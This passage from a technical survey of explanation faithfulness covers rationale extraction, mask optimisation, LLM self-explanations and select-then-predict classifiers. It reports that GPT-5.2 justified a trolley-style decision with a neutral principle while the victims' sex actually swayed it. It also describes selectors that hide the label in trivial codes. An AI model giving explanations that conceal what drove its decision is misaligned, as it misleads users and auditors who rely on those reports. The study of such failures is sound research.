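They mainly measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. With two labels, as long as no removal raises the predicted probability, the candidate with the largest divergence is also the one whose removal lowers that probability most, so the procedure selects directly for comprehensiveness.

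The table compares the best result from settings fixed for the whole dataset with the result of choosing the scorer, length and type separately for each text. Both scores are normalised, so higher is better. The best fixed settings can differ between the two columns.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
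| Film review sentences | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| News topics | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Clinical trial reports | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Comprehensiveness rose and sufficiency fell on every dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute the fall to shorter rationales, which averaged 7% of the text instead of 10% on the clinical trial reports. Varying only the scorer and keeping the length fixed gave a better balance. It raised sufficiency on the news data to 0.44, and its rationales were significantly more sufficient than those of a single fixed scorer in 18 of 24 comparisons.

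The researchers also removed attribution methods from the set one at a time and found that comprehensiveness declined. On the trial reports, removing scaled attention lowered it from 0.84 to 0.70. Such a decline is nearly automatic, because the maximum over a smaller set of candidates cannot exceed the maximum over a larger one, whether or not the extra candidates are good explanations. It therefore gives little support to the researchers' claim that the procedure works. A more demanding comparison would replace the attribution methods with an equal number of random candidates. The outcome is far from certain, because random search did well on sufficiency in the experiments by Hase and colleagues.

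### Optimising a mask

MaRC, the method that Brinner and Zarrieß propose, looks for a good mask directly. It dates from 2023. It gives each word i a mask value mᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1, so a word can be partly selected. The method blends the embedding of each word, xᵢ, with that of a padding token, bᵢ. Padding tokens are fillers that software adds to make texts equally long, and Brinner and Zarrieß expect a classifier to learn that they carry no information. The blending produces two inputs:

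rationale: mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ

complement: (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ + mᵢbᵢ

If p is the classifier's probability for the label to be explained, MaRC searches for the mask with the lowest value of

−log p(rationale) + log p(complement) + λ₁ × (average of m)² − λ₂ × (average of log σ)

The first term is low when the rationale alone supports the label, which is the aim of sufficiency. The second, a complement penalty, pushes any remaining evidence for the label into the rationale. The third penalises long rationales.

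The last term encourages compactness, meaning a few connected passages in place of scattered words. Each word has a weight wᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and its weight also affects the mask values of its neighbours:

mⱼ = sigmoid(sum over i of wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² ÷ σᵢ))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a spread of 2, the next word receives 61% of the weight and a word three places away receives 1%. With a spread of 10, the figures are 90% and 41%. Rewarding large spreads therefore makes neighbouring words enter or leave the rationale together, though a sharp boundary is still possible if the other terms favour it enough.

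The Norvian paragraph shows how the first three terms interact. The table uses the classifier from the earlier sufficiency example, adds invented probabilities for the third sentence alone, and sets λ₁ to 1.

| Rationale | Share of text | p(rationale) | p(complement) | Value of the first three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Third sentence | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
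| Second and third sentences | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Whole paragraph | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The two sentences about the detention have the lowest value, so MaRC would select them. Selecting the whole paragraph would do better on the sufficiency term and the complement penalty, but the length penalty would make its total value higher.

To find the mask, MaRC starts with uniform weights and spreads, then adjusts them in small steps that lower the total loss. An unrestricted search can find unnatural inputs that make a network highly confident for no good reason. To discourage this, the method adds random noise at each step and sets 5% of the mask values to 0 or 1 at random. Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem, however, because an embedding halfway between a word and a padding token resembles nothing in ordinary training data.

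These penalties act only on the mask, so they cannot make the classifier less accurate, as penalties applied during training can. But Brinner and Zarrieß report that extracting one rationale takes hundreds of runs of the network, or two to three minutes for a BERT classifier.

The researchers tested MaRC on one text dataset, the film reviews collected by Zaidan and colleagues, using newer human rationales that cover about 31% of the words. The classifier was 96.5% accurate. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they measured how well the selected passages matched those marked by people, counting a match when two passages shared more than half of their combined text. They also removed each part of the objective in turn.

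| Version of MaRC | Match with human passages (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| No complement penalty | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| No length penalty | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
| No compactness penalty | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |

The complement penalty accounts for much of the comprehensiveness. The compactness penalty mainly improves plausibility, measured by the match with human passages, and slightly lowers comprehensiveness. The full version matched human passages better than every other method compared, the best of which scored 0.125. But Brinner and Zarrieß chose its settings by how coherent the explanations looked, which may have favoured it on this measure.

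The researchers also gave every method the correct label. This makes little difference for a classifier that is nearly always right, but when a classifier is wrong, the method searches for evidence against the decision it is supposed to explain. Namazov and colleagues changed MaRC to use the predicted label because a deployed system never has the correct label.

### When a method optimises its own test

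MaRC minimises the negative logarithm of the rationale's probability and the logarithm of the complement's probability. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the same two probabilities without the logarithms. The criterion used in instance-specific selection is just as close to comprehensiveness. A high score on these metrics for either method therefore partly reflects how well its search worked.

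Brinner and Zarrieß themselves raise this objection against a competitor, Shapley sampling, which reached a comprehensiveness of 0.728 compared with MaRC's 0.518. They call the result unsurprising because Shapley sampling adds words one after another and records the change in output, much as the test does. The argument is fair, but it also applies to MaRC. MaRC's lower score than integrated gradients (0.528) is more telling, because integrated gradients, unlike MaRC, does not search for high scores. The penalty that MaRC uses to favour connected passages may have reduced its comprehensiveness, as the version without that penalty suggests.

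If a user wants to know which words the classifier's confidence depends on when they are replaced with padding, it is sensible to search for them by optimising a score. A high score shows that the search found such words. It adds little evidence that the same words drove the prediction on the full text, because a search over hundreds of masks may also find one that scores well because the classifier behaves oddly on texts altered this way.

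A rationale can score the maximum of 1.0 on both normalised measures even when it contains evidence against the prediction. In one example from Chrysostomou and Aletras, a classifier given a clinical trial report wrongly predicted a significant increase in a bone-healing score at 12 months. A fixed-length rationale scored 1.0 on both measures, although it included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months. The shorter rationale from their own method left that statement out and also scored 1.0, so the measures did not distinguish between the two.

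Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. They therefore turned to mathematical requirements, such as the rule that scores must add up to the change in output. Those requirements exclude some methods, but integrated gradients and the Shapley method both satisfy the rule about the total, so choosing between them requires further arguments.

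A test is more informative if the method did not optimise for it. A researcher could plant a known shortcut, or remove words differently from the way the search did. Namazov and colleagues added a remove-and-retrain test on court cases, and the method that did better on it did worse on the normalised scores.

### Asking a language model for its evidence

Large language models, which generate text in response to instructions, can also act as classifiers. A user can ask such a model for the sentiment of "I hate waking up early", receive the answer "negative", and then ask which word was most important. If the model outputs "hate", researchers call this quoted rationale a self-explanation. It requires one more request instead of hundreds of runs, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the quoted word affected the first answer.

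A quotation is still easy to test, because the quoted word can be masked. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) replaced the quoted word with a redaction marker, gave the altered text to the model in a new session and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. They compared the models' quotations with an attribution score, calculated by redacting each word in turn and recording the fall in the predicted label's probability. The models were two versions of Tulu-2, from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

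On 1,000 tweets, redacting the word that the smaller model named changed its answer 12.4% of the time, while redacting the word with the highest attribution score changed it 34.2% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 13.4% and 30.4%. The attribution score has an advantage because it selects words by redaction, which the test also uses. Its result is also the highest possible on this test, because with two labels, if redacting some single word changes the answer, redacting the word that lowers the answer's probability most also changes it. For roughly two thirds of the tweets, redacting a single word could not have changed the answer, so even a perfectly informed model would have scored only about a third.

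*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, by Patil (2025), compares self-explanations with a different kind of attribution score. The language model DeepSeek-R1 classified texts and wrote an explanation for each answer. Patil checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that mattered most to a separate linear classifier. When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more of the words that supported its label and fewer of those that pointed to another one. As Patil says, this measures agreement with an outside model, and both models may have recognised the same useful words. On news articles, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% when the linear classifier's supporting words were removed and 85.4% when random words were removed. DeepSeek-R1 hardly needed those words, so mentioning them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

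### Training models to quote more faithfully

Doi and colleagues then used their attribution scores to build training examples. For each text, they paired the model's own prediction with the highest-scoring word as the desired explanation. They trained each model on 50,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 from its original training to preserve its other abilities. The table gives the share of one-word quotations that passed the redaction test on new texts.

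| Model | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, before | 0.120 | 0.199 | 0.248 |
| 7 billion, after | 0.300 | 0.457 | 0.199 |
| 13 billion, before | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| 13 billion, after | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.281 |

The share rose in five of the six cases and fell for the smaller model on news. Training on correct labels instead of explanations produced little improvement or made the results worse, so extra training on the task does not explain the gains. There were also gains when the models could quote any number of words, with the smaller model's score on tweets rising from 0.216 to 0.451. That comparison is less strict because a longer list is more likely to change the answer, whatever words it contains.

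On tweets, the smaller model's one-word score after training is not far below the 0.342 that the attribution score reached before training. The model seems to have learned to predict the result of the redactions without carrying them out, which would save a user a lot of computation. It is less clear whether its quotations have become more faithful in a wider sense, because Doi and colleagues used redaction both to choose the training examples and to test the result. MaRC and instance-specific selection have the same circularity. Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has true explanations to train on.

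### Arguments about trusting self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people should not take self-explanations as accounts of how a model reached its decision. They say a language model has no access to information about its own processing and generates the explanation with the same mechanism that produced the answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Because developers train these models to be coherent and helpful, a model can give a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

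The first of these arguments is not conclusive. A model without access to its own processing could still often name the right words, for example because it has learned which words usually matter to models like itself. The results of Doi and colleagues suggest that training can make this happen more often, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual experiments. A language model may give different answers to the same text on different runs, and deleting a comma can change its answer. It may refuse to classify a damaged text, or use general knowledge to classify it. They cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), among others, who found that models may still predict a sentiment after all the words that express it are removed. These are good reasons to repeat each test and compare the result with that of removing random words. They also weaken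 the case against self-explanations, because a low score on an unreliable test is poor evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid damaged texts altogether. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. A model first reads a description of, say, a heart patient, gives a diagnosis and explains it. A second model then predicts the first model's diagnosis for another real patient who differs in at most two characteristics. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

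gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which an explanation reduces the error rate, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases and found gains of 11% to 37%.

An explanation could help in this way just by stating sensible general reasons that most models share. To check this, the researchers substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. These explanations were free text, though, and a short list of quoted words may contain less of that information. Researchers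 could run the same experiment on quotations by showing the second model only the quoted words.

Despite the average gain, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five of the predicting models into a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader of the first explanation would have found the principle reasonable and had no sign that the victims' sex affected the decision.

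## Classifiers that predict from selected text alone

GPT-5.2 could leave the victims' sex out of its explanation because it had read the whole description before answering. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor reads only the text that the selector passes on. The difficulties are how to train a network to make such selections and how much one can conclude from the restriction about the final prediction.

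### Selector, mask and predictor

Lei and colleagues introduced the design that most later models follow, although they called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". The model processes a document in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole text and computes a probability for each token.
2. It draws a mask at random from these probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.8 enters the rationale in about eight draws out of ten.
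3. The predictor receives the selected tokens and computes the output from them.

The simplest version draws each token independently. A second version draws tokens in order and takes earlier draws into account, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

Lei and colleagues trained the model on beer reviews, where the output is a rating between 0 and 1. Each mask has a cost:

cost(mask) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + penalties for long and scattered selections

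For a classifier, the classification loss replaces the squared error. Because the mask is random, training minimises the expected cost, E[cost(mask)], which is the average over every mask the selector might draw, weighted by probability:

objective = sum over all training documents of E[cost(mask)]

The selector and predictor share this objective. Training adjusts the predictor to do better with the text it receives, and the selector to favour text that the predictor does well with. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, point out that without the penalties the selector could pass on the whole text, which would make the model an ordinary classifier.

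### Why a yes-or-no selection blocks gradients

Training lowers the loss by following gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. This works for the predictor but not for a selector that applies a fixed cutoff to token scores. Suppose the selector keeps every token with a score above 0.5, and one token scores 0.62. Raising that score to 0.63 leaves the mask unchanged, so the predictor receives the same text and the loss doesn't change. The gradient is therefore zero and gives no information about whether selecting the token was a good choice.

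If the model draws the mask at random instead, the expected training loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly would mean running the predictor on every possible mask. The 30-token Norvian paragraph has 2³⁰ masks, more than a billion, and the beer reviews are longer, averaging 145 words. Researchers therefore use one of three approximations.

Lei and colleagues used a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning. It relies on an identity:

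gradient of E[cost(mask)] = E[cost(mask) × gradient of log p(mask)]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few random draws are enough to estimate it. Suppose the selector has only one decision to make, whether to pass on the sentence about the judge, and does so with probability p = 0.6. Let the cost be 0.2 with the sentence and 0.7 without it. The expected cost is 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to p is −0.5, so training should raise p. A single draw gives one of two estimates:

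- **Sentence selected:** 0.2 × (1 ÷ 0.6) = 0.33
- **Sentence left out:** 0.7 × (−1 ÷ 0.4) = −1.75

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × (−1.75) = −0.5, the correct value. But six draws out of ten give a positive estimate, which pushes p in the wrong direction. A common remedy is to subtract the average cost, here 0.4, before multiplying. The estimates are then −0.33 and −0.75, which both have the right sign, and their weighted average is still −0.5. Real documents require dozens of decisions at once, and Jain and colleagues found that the results of REINFORCE training on such documents varied widely from run to run.

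The second approach replaces each yes-or-no draw with a relaxed random variable, a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the selector's probability. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe one such variable, Gumbel-softmax, as the usual choice in practice. For a single token it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

m = sigmoid((log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + log(u ÷ (1 − u))) ÷ τ)

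The temperature τ controls how close m comes to 0 or 1. With p = 0.6 and u = 0.5, m is 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. With p = 0.6, m exceeds 0.5 in 60% of draws of u, the same rate at which an ordinary draw would select the token. The randomness comes entirely from u, so for a fixed u a small change in p produces a small change in m, and the gradient can pass through.

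The disadvantage is that m never reaches exactly 0, so a little of every token gets through unless the software rounds the values. Bastings, Aziz and Titov designed a variable called HardKuma to avoid this. To sample it, the selector draws a number between 0 and 1, rescales it to the range −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the example distribution that Bastings and colleagues plot, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and about 21% are exactly 1. The selector learns a separate distribution for each token. Some tokens can still be partly selected, and they count any token with a value above 0 as part of the rationale.

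HardKuma was compared with REINFORCE on the beer reviews. People had marked which sentences in a test set concerned the beer's appearance, smell or palate (how it feels in the mouth). Precision is the percentage of selected words that came from sentences marked for the relevant aspect. The methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
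|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| REINFORCE, original results | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| REINFORCE, repeated for the comparison | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These are measures of plausibility, and lenient ones, because even a full stop counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

A third approach keeps the hard threshold but ignores it when computing gradients. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls this the straight-through estimator and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Hinton. Suppose a paragraph has a score of 0.45, so its mask value is 0 and the predictor does not receive it. If raising the mask value slightly would reduce the loss, the estimator applies the mask's gradient directly to the score, so training raises the score. Once the score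 passes 0.5, the paragraph enters the rationale.

The estimate is biased because it measures the effect of including a tiny fraction of the paragraph, when the model can only include the whole paragraph or leave it out. The 2013 paper notes that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of a network, but not necessarily for more layers. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the estimator has low variance and works well in practice, although an unbiased alternative did significantly better on some tasks. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) uses the straight-through approach in a model that selects paragraphs from human rights cases.

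### When the two parts reinforce a poor choice

Even with good gradients, joint training can settle on the wrong text. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with a two-sentence text in which sentence 1 is more informative. The table shows the loss for each combination of what the selector passes on and what the predictor has learned to use.

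| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector passes sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If an unlucky start leads the selector to pass sentence 2 to the predictor, the predictor learns to use sentence 2, and the loss is 2. Switching only the selector to sentence 1 would raise the loss to 10, and switching only the predictor would raise it to 20. Because either change alone raises the loss, the model never reaches the loss of 1 that it would get by switching both.

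The paper proves that this is a general feature of the objective. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selection probabilities, so it can curve like an arch with a low point at each end. Training that starts near the worse end may settle there. The paper's proposed remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives all the sentences, weighted by their selection probabilities. Training also reduces the gap between the two predictors' losses, which helps the selector escape a bad start. After training, A2R uses only the predictor that receives selected text.

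### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the tokens of every document with an attribution method applied to that classifier, and keep a fixed share of them, either the highest-scoring tokens or the highest-scoring contiguous run.
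3. Train a new classifier from the start on the selected text alone, and use it for the final predictions.

No gradient has to pass through the selection, so ordinary training works at every step. The scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the second classifier receives only the selected text. Researchers can also train a separate network to imitate the selections in step 2, but this did not improve the results.

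The researchers tested FRESH with attention weights and with gradients as scores. They compared it with a classifier that reads the full text, and with REINFORCE training and HardKuma, which they rebuilt with BERT-type networks. The table gives the average macro-F1 for each method's best variant. Macro-F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score per label, then averages the scores over the labels. Its maximum is 1.

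| Dataset | Average tokens | Share kept | Full text | REINFORCE | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

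FRESH did better than REINFORCE on every dataset except news topics. On film review sentences, much of its advantage came from varying less between runs. Across five random starting points, REINFORCE scored from 0.47 to 0.84 and FRESH with attention weights scored from 0.80 to 0.82, so the best REINFORCE run beat the best FRESH run. But on the clinical trial abstracts, no REINFORCE run scored above 0.56.

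The comparison probably understates what the two older methods can achieve. Both tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so the researchers cut their rationales to the required length at test time. They trained only the top two layers of each BERT network and note that blanking out tokens, as HardKuma does, may work badly with so few layers trained. They searched 20 combinations of penalty weights for REINFORCE but kept HardKuma's original settings. FRESH also had four variants to choose from, while each older method had two. The results are good evidence that FRESH is easier to train, but weaker evidence that separate training produces better selections than joint training at its best.

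Jain and colleagues then gave people the predictor's task. Three paid annotators read each rationale from 100 film reviews and 100 reading comprehension questions, guessed the label, and rated the text's readability from 1 to 5.

| Source of rationale | Correct, film reviews | Readability, film reviews | Correct, reading comprehension | Readability, reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
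| Random, contiguous | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| REINFORCE, contiguous | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| REINFORCE, scattered | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

People found contiguous passages easier to read in every comparison. FRESH's 92% is less impressive given that random passages reached 84%, which shows that almost any third of a film review reveals the verdict. On the reading comprehension questions, FRESH beat random passages by four correct answers in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

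### What the design guarantees

The 2021 paper on interlocking describes the main advantage of these models as "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. More exactly, the predictor must give the same output for any two documents with the same selected text, whatever else they contain. Attention weights offer no such guarantee, because a token with a weight of 0.02 can still affect the result.

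The guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is, and no removal test is needed to establish it. It leaves three questions open:

- **Why the selector chose this text.** Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily answer this.
- **How the predictor used the text.** They acknowledge this limit too. A 30% rationale from an average film review contains about 218 tokens, and the prediction may depend on only three of them.
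- **Whether the text is evidence for the label.** The selected text may signal the label through a meaningless pattern, a failure called degeneration.

With FRESH, the guarantee also applies only to the second classifier. The rationales are not guaranteed to explain the decisions of a classifier that a hospital already uses, so the hospital would have to switch to the second classifier to get that guarantee.

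### How mixing paragraphs breaks the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the software removes the unselected text before any part of the predictor processes it. Many networks first convert a document into contextual encodings, in which each paragraph's numbers also contain information from the other paragraphs. If the software masks these encodings instead of the text, unselected text can still affect the prediction.

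Suppose a document has two paragraphs, "Police in Norvia arrested the applicant" and "No judge reviewed his detention", and an encoder represents each paragraph by one number. The first paragraph gets 2 if the country is Norvia and 0 otherwise, and the second gets 1. The encoder then mixes the paragraphs by adding half of each number to the other. The selector keeps only the second paragraph, and the predictor outputs "violation" if the number it receives is above 1.5.

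| Country in the first paragraph | Mask before mixing | Mask after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Norvia | 1: no violation | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2: violation |
| Any other country | 1: no violation | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1: no violation |

When the mask comes after mixing, changing the country changes the prediction, even though the displayed rationale is "No judge reviewed his detention" in both cases. A reader would wrongly conclude that the country did not affect the prediction.

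In the model of Chalkidis and colleagues, a BERT network encodes each paragraph separately, two further layers mix information across the paragraphs, and only then does the mask set the unselected encodings to zero. The researchers acknowledge that the encodings probably leak some information. They found no demographic bias when they inspected the rationales, but they add that demographic features could be hidden in the encodings. Inspecting the rationales is therefore a weak check for bias in this model, since a feature can influence the prediction without appearing in them.

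A researcher can test whether unselected text leaks into the prediction by deleting or rewriting the unselected paragraphs, holding the mask fixed, and running the model again. If the prediction depends only on the selected text, the output cannot change. FRESH passes this test by design because its second classifier encodes the selected text from scratch. This requires another run of a network but keeps the benefits of contextual encoding within the rationale.

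### The selector's choice also needs an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users may learn very little from a guarantee that the classifier predicts only from the selected text, even if it is perfectly enforced. In their film review example, the selector reacted to "Iran" and passed on only "disappointed". Joint training can reward this behaviour. To use invented numbers, suppose 60% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, since many say "not disappointed", but 95% of those that also mention Iran are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only when the review also mentions Iran, then 95% of the reviews where the predictor sees that word are negative. The predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as strong evidence, although it is weak evidence in the data as a whole. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector, because the selector has in effect made the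 decision.

Their second example is a long, mixed review of a book holder, which two imaginary models both classify as positive. One model's selector passes on only the word "nice", while the other's passes on a summary of the product's good and bad points. Both rationales satisfy the exclusion guarantee. But a user cannot check that the holder's sturdiness had no effect on the first model's decision, because the selector read about the sturdiness and may have chosen "nice" because of it. Nothing in the design prevents the second model's selector from making its own decision first either, although this model looks safer because its predictor appears to weigh the evidence.

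The selector can also convey the label through something other than the words it selects. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a selector that selects the beginning of a text for one label and the end for another, so that the predictor could read the label from the positions alone. They use the term "Trojan explanations" for explanations that carry information in such unexpected ways. To test whether this was possible in practice, they trained a separate network to predict each model's decision from only the mask of selected positions. On long film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time for a REINFORCE model and 54.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. On news with four topics, it was right 41.4% and 35.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

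In another test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the label using only the length of the selected text and its numbers of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. For the REINFORCE model on film reviews, this gave 57.8%, against 51.2% for the same counts taken from the full text. They say that these results do not prove that the predictors used such signals. A mask could also reveal the label because of how reviews are written, for instance if unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence. The experiments do show that the signals were available and that the exclusion guarantee does not rule them out.

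Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a selected passage can mislead people who read it as a neutral summary or as evidence for a decision already made. The passage would be a neutral summary only if the selector knew nothing about the classification task, and they knew of no model that met this condition. FRESH doesn't meet it either, because its token scores come from a classifier trained on the labels.

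In Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative, predict-select-verify, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then picks a passage, and the system runs the same predictor on it to confirm that the answer is the same. Since the decision comes first, the selector cannot influence it, and accuracy stays the same as for the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on randomly selected parts of texts to prepare it for short passages.

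This arrangement gives up the exclusion guarantee. The court classifier might rely mainly on "Norvia", yet a lawyer might see only "No judge reviewed his detention" if that sentence alone also led to "violation". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the passage need not contain all the evidence the predictor used, and promise only that it supports the decision. This is close to sufficiency, which post-hoc methods can also test. A select-then-predict model instead guarantees what the predictor did not read, which is most useful when the selector is also simple enough for people to check.

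## How selected text can carry the label without being evidence for it

The predictor in a select-then-predict model receives only the selected text, but that text can still be useless as a rationale. Suppose a selector learns to recognise positive film reviews. It passes on a single full stop from each positive review and nothing from each negative one. The predictor then learns that a full stop means "positive" and an empty input means "negative", so it is right whenever the selector has judged the review correctly. But negative reviews contain full stops too, so a highlighted full stop gives the reader no information about the film or about which words led the selector to pass it on.

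*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration. It occurs when a rationale encodes the label through trivial information, such as punctuation or position, and leaves out the words that explain the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give an example in *FR*, where a beer review complains about the smell ("stale cereal grains dominate"). A trained model of the type that Lei and colleagues introduced selected only a hyphen from the review and correctly predicted "negative".

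The 2019 paper also describes an improvement that can make degeneration worse. A selector may choose badly because it has no access to the label its selection must support, so the improved version first classifies the full text and gives the selector the predicted label. The selector then only has to encode that label in the text it selects. One review called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", with "no head, no lacing", but the selector given the predicted label kept ". looks", "no" and "no".

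The paper adds a penalty that raises the selector's loss when a third network can predict the label from the complement, the text the selector leaves out. If the selector passes on only punctuation, the real evidence stays in the complement and the loss rises. With this penalty, the selector kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

### How little text a code needs

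*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual training objective can favour selections that encode the label. Suppose the text fully determines the label, there are at least as many tokens as labels, and a penalty grows with the number of selected tokens. The best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor is then to select at most one token. The selector works out the label and signals it by which position it selects, so a 30-token paragraph can signal up to 30 labels. If the label is uncertain, different selections can stand for different probabilities of a label. For example, selecting the first token could mean 0.95 and selecting the second could mean 0.60.

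Researchers add length penalties to make rationales readable. These penalties favour rationales that signal the label through a code instead of containing evidence for it, because a code needs fewer tokens than real evidence does. The proof describes the optimum of the training objective, which real training may not reach.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues showed that a selector can come close to conveying the label through its choice of pixels alone. A method called L2X selected one of the 784 pixels in each image, and its predictor predicted the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. To measure how much the pixels themselves revealed, the researchers trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with about half the pixels masked at random. These masks were unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from which pixels were selected.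 Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, close to guessing among ten digits.

The same idea works as a training method, called REAL-X. Its predictor trains only on random masks, and the selector has to find pixels that help this predictor. Because the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, training cannot produce an arbitrary code between the two. REAL-X was 93.8% accurate on the digits, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received whole images, and EVAL-X was 86.7% accurate on the pixels REAL-X selected. The experiments covered images and artificial data, so they don't show how much accuracy the method would lose on long documents.

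If a selector encodes the label in its choice of text, retraining a classifier on the selected text does not expose the code, because the new classifier can learn it too. The second classifier in FRESH could also learn such a code, but FRESH does not reward its selector for inventing one. This may be why Jacovi and Goldberg could predict FRESH's decisions from the mask less often than those of a REINFORCE model.

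### Codes that look like evidence

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model whose code is harder to notice than a lone full stop. An ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. If it predicts a positive label, the selector passes on the first word of the review, and if it predicts a negative one, the first two words. The predictor then only has to count the words to recover the label. The model is as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but the selected words do not explain that classifier's reasoning.

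A complement penalty does not solve this. The selector can pass on all the real evidence and add the cue of one or two opening words, and the predictor can use only the cue. The complement is then uninformative, which satisfies the penalty, and the rationale looks more reasonable than before. The code can also consist entirely of sensible words, as when the selector passes on the three most positive words after a positive verdict and the three most negative after a negative one. A reader of a mixed review would then see "wonderful" or "dull" depending on the verdict, regardless of the reason for it.

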